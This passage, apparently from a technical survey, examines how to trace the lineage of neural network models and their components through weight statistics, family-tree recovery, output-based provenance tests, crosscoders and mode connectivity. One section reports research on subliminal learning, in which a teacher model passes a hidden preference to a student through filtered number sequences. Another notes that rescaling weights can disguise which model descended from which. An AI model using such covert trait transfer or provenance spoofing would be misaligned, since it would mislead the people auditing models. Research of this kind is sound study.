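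A one-weight model shows why this can help. Let $f(x)=\theta^2x$, and let the child have $\theta=2.1$, so that its output for $x=1$ is 4.41. Candidates with weights 2 and −2 both output 4, so we can't choose between them from their outputs alone. But the slope with respect to $\theta$ is $2\theta$, so linear extrapolation to the child's weight gives $4+4\times0.1=4.4$ from the first candidate and $4-4\times4.1=-12.4$ from the second.

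Yu and Wang tested the method on seven public ResNet-18 image classifiers and their fine-tunes. For children fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, comparing parent and child directly by average absolute difference identified the right parent 90.2% of the time, and the linear prediction raised this to 94.6%. With CKA, the figures were 45.8% and 47.6%. Yu and Wang suggest that measures like CKA discard differences that a rotation could remove, and that these differences are often the best clues to lineage.

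Their second method trains a classifier on the weights and activations of known parent-child pairs. It was right 99.9% of the time on the same task. It also correctly identified the original ancestor for 97.8% of models that had gone through three rounds of fine-tuning.

Yu and Wang assembled a vision transformer from layers of several pretrained models, fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, and used the classifier to identify the source of each layer. It was right every time, although the probability it assigned to the correct source ranged from 37% to 93%. This is a single constructed case with a short list of possible sources, but it shows that lineage detection can work on individual layers, not just whole models.

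The linear approximation can't establish the direction of descent, because it works about as well from child to parent as from parent to child. In the one-weight example, approximating from the child gives $4.41-4.2\times0.1=3.99$ for the parent's output, which is actually 4. Approximating from a sibling with weight 1.9 gives 4.37 for the child's output, also close to the actual 4.41. If the true parent is missing from the list of candidates, the method will still select one of them.

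### Weight statistics that indicate direction

To find the direction, one needs a quantity that training reliably pushes one way. Yu and Wang (2025), in *Neural Phylogeny*, proposed the norm of the weights, $\|\theta\|$. They argue that it grows during training, so the model with the smaller norm in a related pair should be the parent. If fine-tuning changes the weights by $\delta$, then

$$\|\theta_0+\delta\|^2=\|\theta_0\|^2+2\,\theta_0\cdot\delta+\|\delta\|^2.$$

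The last term is always positive, but the middle one is negative when training shrinks the existing weights. Weight decay, a common rule, does this by pulling every weight slightly towards zero at each step. In Yu and Wang's theory, the norm still grows if the decay is mild.

On public models, the norm gave the right direction for 95% to 97% of pairs in three versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, 89% in Llama 2, and 58% in Llama 3, which is barely above the 50% expected by chance. Yu and Wang also needed some known pairs to get these results, because they used a tenth of the models to choose which weights to include in the norm. Direction is evidently harder to determine than relatedness, since a trained detector separated related from unrelated pairs perfectly in all five families but got the direction wrong for a fifth of the related Llama 3 pairs.

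Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, used kurtosis instead. For the weights $w$ of a layer with mean $\mu$, it is

$$k=\frac{E[(w-\mu)^4]}{\big(E[(w-\mu)^2]\big)^2}.$$

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and a few extreme weights can raise kurtosis a lot. Horwitz and colleagues found that it rises during broad training on general data and falls during specialised fine-tuning. They attribute this to a model needing a greater variety of weight values for general data than for a narrow task.

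The parent of a specialised fine-tune should have higher kurtosis than its child, but if a developer continues the broad training of a base model, the parent should have lower kurtosis. A researcher therefore has to know what kind of training separated two models before using kurtosis to infer which came first. A researcher who is wrong about the training will mistake the child for the parent.

The two proposals are hard to reconcile. When the average weight is close to zero, the squared norm divided by the number of weights is nearly the same as the variance. Horwitz and colleagues also tested variance, but found that only kurtosis moved consistently in one direction during fine-tuning. Their experiments used different models from Yu and Wang's, so the disagreement may just mean that neither rule is general.

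Both statistics are also easy to manipulate. Shuffling the hidden units changes neither, but rescaling them changes both without affecting the network's outputs, so somebody could make a parent model look like a child model.

### Building a family tree

Horwitz and colleagues combined direction with distance to reconstruct whole trees. For ordinary fine-tuning, they averaged the L2 distance between two models over the layers. For low-rank adaptation (LoRA), they used the rank of the difference between the models' weight matrices. LoRA freezes the original weight matrices and adds to each a trained product $BA$ of two thin matrices, whose shared dimension $r$ is called the rank. A child then differs from its parent by a matrix of rank at most $r$, while two siblings with ranks $r_1$ and $r_2$ can differ by a matrix of rank $r_1+r_2$. Siblings are therefore usually farther from each other than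 from their parent.

The same tends to hold for ordinary fine-tuning. If two siblings each move a distance of 1 from their parent in unrelated directions, they end up $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ apart. When Horwitz and colleagues fine-tuned one vision transformer three times with the same settings and different seeds, every sibling was closer to the parent than to the other siblings.

The algorithm first groups the models into families by distance. Within a family, each arrow from one model to another is weighted by the distance between them, plus a penalty if the arrow goes against the direction of descent suggested by kurtosis. It then finds the set of arrows with the lowest total weight that connects all the models in the family and gives each one, except the root, exactly one parent.

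For example, suppose that A is the parent of B and B is the parent of C, with distances of 1 between neighbours and 1.41 between A and C. The recommended setting adds a penalty of about 0.23 for each arrow that points the wrong way. The true chain has the lowest total, 2.00. Making both B and C children of A gives 2.41. Starting from B, with arrows to A and C, gives 2.23 because the arrow to A is reversed. Reversing the whole chain gives 2.46.

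In collections of 105 vision transformers from five families, the method recovered 94% of relationships after full fine-tuning and 96% to 100% after LoRA, while guessing would recover about 5%. A relationship counted only if both the link and its direction were correct. In a deeper tree of 121 models and five generations, accuracy was 79%. The method also recovered three of the four links between five public versions of Stable Diffusion. Its one mistake was identifying version 1.4 as a child of version 1.3, when the two are siblings.

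Such a tree contains only the models in the collection. If two siblings are present and their parent isn't, the algorithm will connect them as parent and child. A researcher tracing a component's origin would then look in the wrong model.

### Provenance from outputs alone

Companies often let people use a model without publishing its weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) therefore compares the outputs of two models, using multiple hypothesis testing to judge whether they are more alike than chance would explain. Over 90% of the pairs it flagged were related, and it found over 80% of all related pairs. *Stemma* (2026), which needs only text from the suspect model, counts two models as related if they are identical or "linked through model derivation", without specifying which was derived from the other.

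Similar behaviour can mislead here too. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* reports that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its real derivative. Its own test looks for traces of the order in which the base saw its training examples. Language models tend to remember recent examples better than earlier ones, much as a palimpsest, a reused manuscript, shows its latest text most clearly. The test calculates

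$$\rho\big(\log \mu(x_i),\, t_i\big),$$

the rank correlation between the probability that the suspect model $\mu$ gives to each training example $x_i$ and the position $t_i$ of that example in the base's training. If the developer shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model has no reason to prefer the later examples. For more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo models, the p-value was at most about $10^{-8}$ in all but six cases.

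This approach could in principle show which model descends from which. Suppose a developer shuffles the pretraining and fine-tuning data separately, so that each stage has its own data order. A suspect model that shows traces of both orders descends from the fine-tune, or at least learned from its outputs. A model that shows traces of only the pretraining order probably branched off earlier, so it may be the base or a sibling of the fine-tune. This second inference is weaker, because a short fine-tuning run might leave traces too faint to detect.

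None of these tests can show whether a particular component was inherited. The probability of a sentence depends on all the layers together, and many different sets of components could produce the same probabilities. If a developer replaced one attention head in a fine-tune with a freshly trained one, traces of the training order would probably survive in the rest of the model. The test would then correctly indicate that the model descends from the base model, even though that head does not.

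### Merged models and transplanted updates

A family tree gives each model one parent, but developers can combine models. The simplest merge averages two sets of weights, so each weight becomes $w=\tfrac12(a+b)$ and has two ancestors. Horwitz and colleagues took three unrelated pretrained vision transformers (DINO, MAE and one trained on ImageNet labels) and merged them in pairs. They then fine-tuned the merged models and compared the results with the average weights of each possible parent's own fine-tunes.

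| Merged parents | Cosine with ImageNet family | Cosine with DINO family | Cosine with MAE family |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and DINO | 0.976 | 0.192 | −0.001 |
| ImageNet and MAE | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.524 |
| DINO and MAE | −0.001 | 0.303 | 0.940 |

Both parents stand out in every row. But DINO looks like a minor contributor, although it supplied exactly half of each average. The likely reason is that its weights are smaller. If $a$ and $b$ are unrelated, the cosine between their average and $a$ is

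$$\frac{\|a\|}{\sqrt{\|a\|^2+\|b\|^2}},$$

and the squares of the two cosines add up to 1. In the table they add up to between 0.97 and 0.99. The structural criterion therefore identifies the parents but misjudges their shares. The historical criterion gives both parents an equal share in every weight, yet it doesn't follow that any of their components survived, because averaging units that don't correspond can destroy what both of them did.

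Merging two fine-tunes of one base is less destructive because their units still correspond to each other. After ordinary post-training, a component of the merged model will closely resemble its counterparts in both fine-tunes and the base, so we can't assign it to one parent by similarity alone. By the historical criterion, its parents are the components in the two fine-tunes, and its only grandparent is the one in the base.

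A developer can also move only the effect of fine-tuning from one model to another. For example, one could subtract the weights of Llama 3.0 from those of its fine-tune and add the difference to Llama 3.1:

$$w_{new}=w_{3.1}+(w_{3.0}'-w_{3.0}).$$

Adding an update trained on Llama 3.0 to the weights of Llama 3.1 makes sense only if the units of the two base models correspond. Under the structural criterion, every component of the result would count as inherited from Llama 3.1, because post-training updates are usually small compared with the weights. The link to Llama 3.0 appears only after subtracting $w_{3.1}$, which leaves exactly the original update. Under the historical criterion, the ancestry is mixed. A head's original weights come from Llama 3.1, but the change to them comes from training on Llama 3.0. If the head does something new, that ability may come from the change, even though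 it is smaller than the original weights.

### Duplicated layers

SOLAR-10.7B joins the first 24 layers of Mistral-7B to its last 24, so layer 9 of Mistral has descendants at positions 9 and 25. The same pattern occurs in genes, where biologists use the term paralogues for copies that arose by duplication and orthologues for counterparts that separated when one species split into two.

By the historical criterion, both copies are equally inherited. A structural comparison gives the same result at first, since both copies are identical to the original. But if the researcher allows only one-to-one pairings, sixteen of SOLAR's layers would be left unmatched and might be mistaken for new ones. A comparison by position would also miss the copy at position 25. That copy receives the output of Mistral's layer 24 instead of layer 8, so its activations can differ from the original's even before further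 training.

Developers can also copy one feed-forward layer into several experts of a mixture-of-experts model. All the experts then descend from the same layer, but the router that chooses between them is usually new. With further training, the experts may divide the original layer's functions among themselves, as duplicated genes sometimes do. A structural test might then identify only the least-changed expert as inherited, although the others have the same ancestry.

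### Distillation and subliminal learning

In distillation, a student model learns its teacher's behaviour without copying the teacher's weights. If the student was initialised separately, neither the historical criterion nor a test based on the numbering of units connects it with the teacher, though a comparison of activations may still find strong similarities.

A student can also start from one model's weights and learn from another model as its teacher. Yu and Wang fine-tuned ResNet-18 models while pushing their outputs towards those of a separate teacher. Their trained classifier still identified the model that supplied the weights 99.1% of the time, almost the same as without the teacher. The linear method's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 93.6%.

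Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues discovered in 2025 that distillation can pass on traits with no apparent connection to the training data. They called this subliminal learning. The basic experiment has four steps:

1. A teacher receives a hidden instruction to love owls, and continues sequences of random-looking numbers.
2. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything other than numbers.
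3. They fine-tune a student on the rest. The student starts from the same base as the teacher and never sees the instruction.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often names the owl.

In the original experiments the preference did not pass between models with different bases. Cloud and colleagues' theory explains why a shared starting point should help. Let teacher and student start from $\theta_0$, let training have changed the teacher's weights by a small amount $\delta$, and let $J$ contain the slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. One gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by $\eta J^\top J\delta$, and the overlap of this step with the teacher's change is

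$$\delta\cdot(\eta J^\top J\delta)=\eta\,\|J\delta\|^2\ge 0.$$

When the student and teacher share a starting point, imitating the teacher on any input never moves the student away from the teacher, and usually moves it closer. If the student starts elsewhere, its slopes differ, and the overlap between its update and the teacher's can be positive or negative.

The proof assumes a single step from shared weights, as *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out. It also doesn't directly cover a teacher that was only given an instruction, because the instruction doesn't change the teacher's weights. For that case, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the instruction acts roughly like a fixed direction added to the teacher's activations, and that the student's weights learn to add a similar direction.

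Later experiments confirmed the effect but gave conflicting results about when it occurs. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks, disappeared with full fine-tuning, and didn't occur in Llama 3.1. It also depended on context. One student model named wolves in 98% of its answers when the prompt opened with the same sentence as in training, and in 1% when that sentence named a different assistant. The untrained model named them in 9%.

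Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute the title claim. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the effect no longer peaked at intermediate ranks but grew stronger as the rank decreased. With 25,800 examples from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. But full fine-tuning also transmitted the preference when they used far more data, so LoRA isn't essential.

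Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran the most informative replication for questions of ancestry, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They varied what the teacher's and student's base models had in common, and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

| What the two bases share | Students above every control | Median gain among those, in percentage points |
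|---|---|---|
| Pythia: the same trained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: initialisation, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order, but not initialisation | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: the same trained model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: initialisation, but not training text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: training text, but not initialisation | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |

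Transfer is statistically significant in every row, so it doesn't require a shared initialisation. Sharing one helped a good deal in Pythia and apparently not at all in OLMo. Sharing the whole trained model helped most in both. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required fine-tuning for so long that the students' general language ability suffered. Tang and colleagues had to retrain two of the Pythia models because the public versions, which supposedly had different initialisations, turned out to have the same one.

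Subliminal transfer is thus poor evidence of common descent, since weaker forms of it occur between unrelated models. It also shows how common descent can suggest the wrong origin for a feature. Suppose one fine-tune of a base model learns to prefer owls from text about owls, and a second fine-tune of the same base picks up the preference by training on numbers the first one generated. Both may contain a similar direction that favours owls. The second model's weights, and perhaps its general representation of owls, came from the base, but its preference came from the first fine-tune. A researcher who compared only the two fine-tunes would naturally conclude that they had inherited the direction from the base, but testing the base would show that it had no such preference.

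## Continuity: following a component through training

Checkpoints saved while the second model trained on the numbers would show when its preference for owls appeared. Comparing only the base with its finished fine-tune leaves out these intermediate states. Under the continuity criterion, a component of the fine-tune is the same one that the base had if an unbroken series of states connects the two.

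Let $c_0$ be the component in the base model, $c_T$ the component in the fine-tuned model, and $c_1, c_2, \dots$ its states after each step of fine-tuning. The component is continuous if a training step produced each state after $c_0$ from the one before it. A property of the component, such as copying repeated phrases, is continuous if the component has it in every state. This test gives the right answer in cases of preemption, where the counterfactual test fails, because a copying head that fine-tuning leaves unchanged has the property at every step.

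The intermediate states have to come from the actual training run, and each has to be a cause of the next. Brigandt made the same demand of homologous parts in a lineage. A smooth series of intermediates isn't enough by itself. We can calculate one between any two models with the same layout, even unrelated ones, by taking weighted averages of their parameters, but no training run produced those averages.

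### Gradual replacement

An old puzzle concerns a ship whose owners replace one plank at a time until none of the original wood is left. Each repair is small, but it is unclear whether the result is still the same ship. Weight decay does something similar to a network. If its strength is $\lambda$, each step multiplies a weight by $1-\eta\lambda$ before adding the update, so that after $T$ steps

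$$w_T=(1-\eta\lambda)^T\,w_0+\text{contributions of the updates}.$$

With $\eta=0.0003$ and $\lambda=0.1$, 97% of the original weight remains after 1,000 steps and only 5% after 100,000. (The final weight still depends on the original indirectly, because every update depended on the weights at the time.)

Similarity can disappear in the same way. Suppose each checkpoint of a head has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the previous one, and the changes are unrelated. The cosine similarity with the original after $n$ checkpoints is about $0.99^n$, which is 0.37 after 100 checkpoints and below 0.01 after 500. Ordinary post-training changes heads much less than this, so the puzzle matters more for models with much longer training, like the Qwen coding and mathematics versions.

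If anything makes a component's last state in training the same component as its first, it isn't a fixed index. If a developer overwrites head 7 of layer 12 with random numbers, the index stays the same but nothing of the old head remains. If she shuffles the heads instead, the same heads remain at different indices.

Unbroken function isn't a good criterion for continuity either. Many of the heads that Yin and Steinhardt followed changed from induction heads into function-vector heads, and it would be odd to say that a new head had replaced each one. A function can also pass from one head to another without ever being absent from the model.

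The chain of updates is the best candidate for identifying the same neuron or head throughout training. Overwriting a head with random numbers breaks the chain because the new weights don't depend on the old ones, while a recorded shuffle leaves it intact. But by this criterion, as by the historical one, a component can remain the same even if its function changes. To find out whether the function persisted, we have to measure it at successive checkpoints.

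### How a crosscoder works

Features are harder to follow, because they have no address to look up. Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint would produce a separate list of directions each time, with no indication of which ones correspond. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder in 2024 as a way of finding one list for several layers or models at once, and researchers soon used it to compare base models with their chat versions. It can also compare checkpoints:

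1. Run the same text through every checkpoint $c$ and record the activations $a^c(x)$ of one layer for each token $x$.
2. Combine them into a single sparse code, a list of amounts $f_i(x)$ that all the checkpoints share:
$$f(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_c W^c_{enc}\,a^c(x)+b\Big).$$
3. Rebuild each checkpoint's activations from that code with a decoder of its own, which contains a direction $d_i^c$ for every feature:
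$$\hat a^c(x)=\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i^c+b^c.$$
4. Adjust all the weights to reduce
$$\sum_c\|a^c(x)-\hat a^c(x)\|^2+\lambda\sum_c\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i^c\|.$$

The amount $f_i$ is the same for every checkpoint, but the direction $d_i^c$ can differ in angle and length. Its length, the decoder norm, indicates how strongly the feature is present in checkpoint $c$. Suppose a model learns to recognise French between checkpoints A and B. On French text, B's decoder needs a direction for French to rebuild B's activations. A's activations contain no such feature, so a French direction in A's decoder would only add error and raise the penalty in the last term. Training therefore shrinks A's direction towards zero. If the norms end up at 0.1 for A and 1.9 for B, B has 95% of the total, and we can conclude that the feature formed between the two checkpoints.

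Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, tested this interpretation of the norms. For each feature and checkpoint, they trained a simple classifier to predict from that checkpoint's activations whether the feature was active. Classifiers tended to make smaller errors when the norm was larger, with an average correlation of −0.87.

A crosscoder has no information about training history. It assigns two directions to one feature because they are useful on the same text, and it could do the same for two unrelated models that converged on similar features. When the checkpoints come from one run, the researcher knows from the run that they are connected. Even then, the crosscoder can't distinguish a feature that persisted from one that was replaced by another with the same pattern of activity.

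### Features that emerge, persist or fade

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on 32 of the 154 public checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Most features followed one of two patterns. Some were present in the random initialisation, dropped suddenly and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. The others began to form mainly around step 1,000 of 143,000.

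Most features that formed during training in the smaller model lasted. Ge and colleagues counted a feature as present when its decoder norm exceeded 0.3, and found most of these features in over 60% of the checkpoints. That is close to the maximum for a feature that formed at step 1,000, since only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%) date from that step or later.

The directions of these features before and after step 1,000 were nearly orthogonal. After that they turned slowly, and the final directions still clearly resembled those from soon after step 1,000. The sharp turn looks like an extreme case of replacement, in which a feature keeps its place in the crosscoder while its direction changes completely. It may instead be an artifact, because most of these features hardly existed before step 1,000, and the crosscoder's design leaves even an absent feature with a small decoder norm. The directions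 measured before that step may never have represented anything.

A better example of replacement comes from sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", in which the model has to match a plural verb to a distant subject. Ge and colleagues estimated how much each feature contributed to the right verb at each checkpoint. Three features were the largest contributor at different checkpoints. One marks compound subjects and the phrases that separate subject from verb, and the other two mark the end of such phrases. The model continued to perform the task throughout these changes.

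Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, made this kind of causal contribution their main measure. They used 1-billion-parameter models from three families, Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, and trained crosscoders on sets of two or three checkpoints. They chose the checkpoints by looking for jumps in accuracy on subject-verb agreement and for shifts in the middle layer's activations. One Pythia set contained the model after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training.

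Their measure starts from the model's preference for the wrong verb form:

$$m(x)=\log p(\text{wrong}\mid x)-\log p(\text{correct}\mid x).$$

The indirect effect of a feature, $IE$, is the increase in $m$ when its activation is set to zero. It is positive if the feature was helping. The relative indirect effect is each checkpoint's share of the total:

$$r_c=\frac{|IE_c|}{\sum_{c'}|IE_{c'}|}.$$

If zeroing a feature raises $m$ by 0, 0.6 and 0.2 at the three checkpoints, its shares are 0, 0.75 and 0.25. Bayazit and colleagues approximated the effects with gradients, because zeroing thousands of features one by one would take too long. These are some of the Pythia features they describe:

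| What the feature responds to | Share at 1 billion tokens | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Compound nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

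During training, importance tended to shift from features for particular word pieces to features for grammatical categories. Accuracy hardly changed after 4 billion tokens, but many features mattered only at that point or only at 286 billion tokens. Stable behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the same components still produce it.

Because the formula uses absolute values, a feature that helps by 0.5 at one checkpoint and hurts by 0.5 at another gets equal shares at both, as if its role hadn't changed. The crosscoder also reconstructs some checkpoints less accurately than others. Replacing the middle layer's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions raised the loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens but by 0.54 at 286 billion, so a feature that seems to have disappeared by the end may be one that the crosscoder failed to capture there.

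Several features may also merge into one during training, and BLOOM, a multilingual model, is a possible example. At 6 billion tokens it had a feature for main verbs that responded only to English. Later checkpoints had more features that responded to several languages, and by 341 billion tokens the most important features for different languages overlapped more, especially among languages in the Latin script. Bayazit and colleagues describe this as language-specific features merging. But a new multilingual feature could also have formed alongside the old ones and made them redundant. Counts of shared features at three checkpoints aren't enough to tell which happened, and the old features would be ancestors of the new one only if they had merged.

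### What happens between checkpoints

The "man" feature shows how much depends on the choice of checkpoints. If Bayazit and colleagues had compared only the first and last, it would have looked like a feature that kept its importance throughout training. They found the gap because they included the middle one. (The direction itself may have survived the gap, because the measure tracks a feature's importance for one task and not its presence.)

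Of the 286 billion tokens in that Pythia run, 282 billion came between the second and third checkpoints. In that interval, a feature could form and vanish, or fade and form again, without the crosscoder showing it. A head's function could also move to another head and back undetected. Ge and colleagues could see the drop and recovery around step 128 only because Pythia's developers had saved checkpoints very frequently early in training, and they would have missed it with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps.

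Using more checkpoints narrows the gaps between them, but the memory and computation a crosscoder needs grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints. For many public fine-tunes, nobody outside the developer has any intermediate checkpoints, so outside researchers have only indirect evidence from the finished models.

### Copies that split during training

The loss barrier between two models is one kind of indirect evidence. If it is about zero without any reordering of units, the models are linearly connected. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, investigated how much training two image classifiers have to share to be linearly connected. They trained a network for $k$ steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end with different random data orders and image alterations. Then they tested mixtures of the copies' weights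 in 30 proportions and recorded how far the error rose above the two copies' average, treating a rise of less than 2 percentage points as no barrier.

| Network | Training images | Shared training needed for connected copies |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | none |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

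When the copies shared only their random initialisation, mixtures of every network except LeNet did no better than random guessing. Copies that split later are connected, apparently not just because they have less time to drift apart. When Frankle and colleagues gave copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 a full-length training run after the split, however late it came, the results hardly changed.

Linear connectivity therefore tests for a different kind of shared history from the independence tests of Zhu and colleagues. Their tests treat two models with the same random initialisation as dependent, but in most of these networks a shared initialisation was not enough for linear connectivity. If two models have their hidden units in the same order but a high barrier between them, one explanation is that they separated early in training.

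Fine-tunes of one base share all of its training, so we would expect them to be connected. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, tested this with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned it twice on each of several new tasks, including recognising clip art and diagnosing disease from chest X-rays, and also trained pairs of networks on the same tasks from random weights. They generally found no barrier between two fine-tunes, and some mixtures did slightly better than either model. The pairs trained from random weights had clear barriers between them, even when both networks started from the same weights.

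The fine-tunes were also closer to each other in weight space. For clip art, the L2 distance between two fine-tunes was 178, compared with 822 between two networks trained from random weights. The gap was much smaller for chest X-rays (200 compared with 255), so distance alone would have been a poor test there.

### What a fine-tune keeps from its base

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, relate the barrier to how a network reaches its answers. They call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both models' performance unaffected. For example, changing the background should hurt a model that recognises aeroplanes by the blue sky around them, but not one that recognises them by shape. They conjecture that if no straight path of low loss connects two models, even after allowing for permutations and other symmetries, the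 models are mechanistically dissimilar. They prove this only for a network with one hidden layer in a simplified setting, and support the general claim with experiments.

In those experiments, Lubana and colleagues drew a small box on CIFAR-10 images, whose position indicated the correct class. Networks trained on these images learned to use the box. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on images without boxes. The table shows ResNet-18 models whose original training data had boxes on 60% of the images. They fine-tuned one on 2,500 images in the ordinary way with small steps. They trained the other with an extra objective that creates a barrier between it and the base and discourages it from using the box.

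| Test images | Accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy after barrier-creating fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.8% | 74.1% |
| Box in the position for the correct class | 98.7% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| Box kept, but the picture replaced with one from a random class | 90.1% | 8.8% |

In the last row, an answer counts as correct if it matches the box, and guessing would score about 10%. The ordinary fine-tune still followed the box instead of the picture 90% of the time. Images without boxes can't have taught it this, so it must have inherited the ability from its base. This is close to the counterfactual test with $\Delta$ near 1. The same argument works whenever the fine-tuning data couldn't have produced the property.

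The other fine-tune came from the same base even though a barrier separates the two, so a barrier doesn't disprove common descent. Fine-tuning with large steps also produced barriers in Lubana and colleagues' experiments. In language models, barriers can appear without anyone trying to produce them. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that text classifiers fine-tuned from one base can end up in a small set of separate low-loss regions, much like the clusters in Saphra's essay. Differences in neuron order within each attention head didn't explain the separation, since the matching algorithm left every neuron in its place.

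Connectivity can also miss part of a model's ancestry. *Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks* (2023) describes a way to take the changes training made to one network, reorder them to fit a second network's units, and add them to the second network. After some fine-tuning, the result was in nearly the same low-loss region as a model fine-tuned from the second network in the normal way. Connectivity would link this hybrid to the second network but wouldn't show that some of its changes came from the first.

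The main difficulty with using a loss barrier to support a claim about one head or neuron is that it is a single number for the whole network. For example, two of Neyshabur and colleagues' fine-tuned chest X-ray models had no barrier between them, but the CKA between their activations was 0.82 in the first main block of layers and only 0.16 in the last. That 0.16 is higher than the 0.04 for two networks trained from random weights, but far too low to conclude that each unit in one fine-tuned model has a counterpart in the other.

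To test a single layer, one can restore the base model's weights in that layer and leave the other layers as they are. If the fine-tuned model works as well as before, it doesn't need the changes fine-tuning made to that layer. Neyshabur and colleagues used this test and a refinement that adds random noise to the weights. Layers nearer the output tolerated less disturbance, and the final classification layer was critical in the fine-tuned model, as expected after a change of task. The same procedure would work for one attention head, but unchanged performance wouldn't prove that the head matters, because other heads might compensate for any damage.

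### Switching off heads during training

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) show this sort of compensation clearly. They trained small transformers with two layers of attention heads and nothing else. Each training example showed two labeled handwritten characters, then repeated one of them without its label, which the network had to predict. The labels changed from example to example, so the network could only succeed by finding the character's earlier occurrence and copying its label. Several of the eight heads in the second layer became strong induction heads.

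Head 3 was the strongest. When Singh and colleagues switched it off after training, accuracy fell by about 1%. When they switched off all the other heads instead, accuracy was about 98%. A researcher who removed one head at a time would have concluded that most of them did nothing, although several could perform much of the task alone.

More unusually, they can fix any activation at a chosen value throughout training, which they call clamping. The rest of the network then has to adapt to that fixed value. In one experiment, they left only one of the eight second-layer heads on from the start of training, and repeated this for each head with the same initial weights. Every head learned the task, but more slowly than the full network did. Head 3 was the fastest, and some heads took much longer than others.

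These results show a real case of preemption. Head 3 became the main induction head when all eight were present, but other heads could have learned the task if head 3 had been switched off from the start. In the counterfactual test, $\Delta$ is therefore about 0 for "the network contains an induction head", because the network would have had one without head 3, and 1 for "head 3 is an induction head".

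Clamping also helps explain why induction heads often appear suddenly. Singh and colleagues fixed different parts of the computation and identified three smaller circuits that each develop smoothly. The interaction between these circuits may cause the sudden improvement. One of them copies the label to the output, a step that researchers had generally assumed to be easy. A researcher who saved checkpoints only before and after the sudden improvement might think the induction head had no precursors.

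These networks started from random weights, so the experiments concern how heads form rather than what a fine-tuned model inherits. But clamping would allow a version of the counterfactual test. One could fine-tune a base model twice, once normally and once with a chosen head's output fixed at zero, and then check whether other components of the second model perform that head's function.

### Tracing a head to its training data

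Another kind of intervention changes the data and leaves the network alone. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, developed a method for finding the training examples that most affect a particular component. It relies on influence functions, which estimate what would happen if one training example $z$ counted slightly more. For a component with weights $u$ and a score $f$ for how well it does its job, the influence is

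$$I(z)=-\nabla_u L(z)^\top H_u^{-1}\,\nabla_u f.$$

The gradient $\nabla_u L(z)$ describes how the loss on the example changes with the component's weights, and $\nabla_u f$ does the same for the score. $H_u$ contains the second derivatives of the loss, which correct for its curvature in each direction. The influence is high if training on $z$ pushes the component's weights in a direction that improves the score.

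Chen and colleagues applied this to induction heads and previous-token heads in four small Pythia models, using the data from the period when the heads formed. The estimate is approximate, so they tested it by retraining. They removed the most influential examples in some runs and duplicated them in others, using at most 10% of the data. Removal suppressed or delayed the heads, and duplication made them form sooner. Removing or adding the same number of random examples had almost no effect.

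Many of the examples that most influenced induction heads were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX code, or the same few letters over and over. The exact text doesn't seem to matter much. When Chen and colleagues had a language model write programs that generate similar patterns, adding the artificial text raised induction scores by 10% to 16% in the four models. Examples that influenced one induction head also affected the others.

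However, no small group of examples was necessary. The heads eventually reached similar scores with or without the most influential examples, and the induction score still rose when the researchers ignored 95% of the examples in the critical period. The data affected when the heads formed more than whether they formed. It would therefore be misleading to say that an induction head came from a particular text, even the most influential one.

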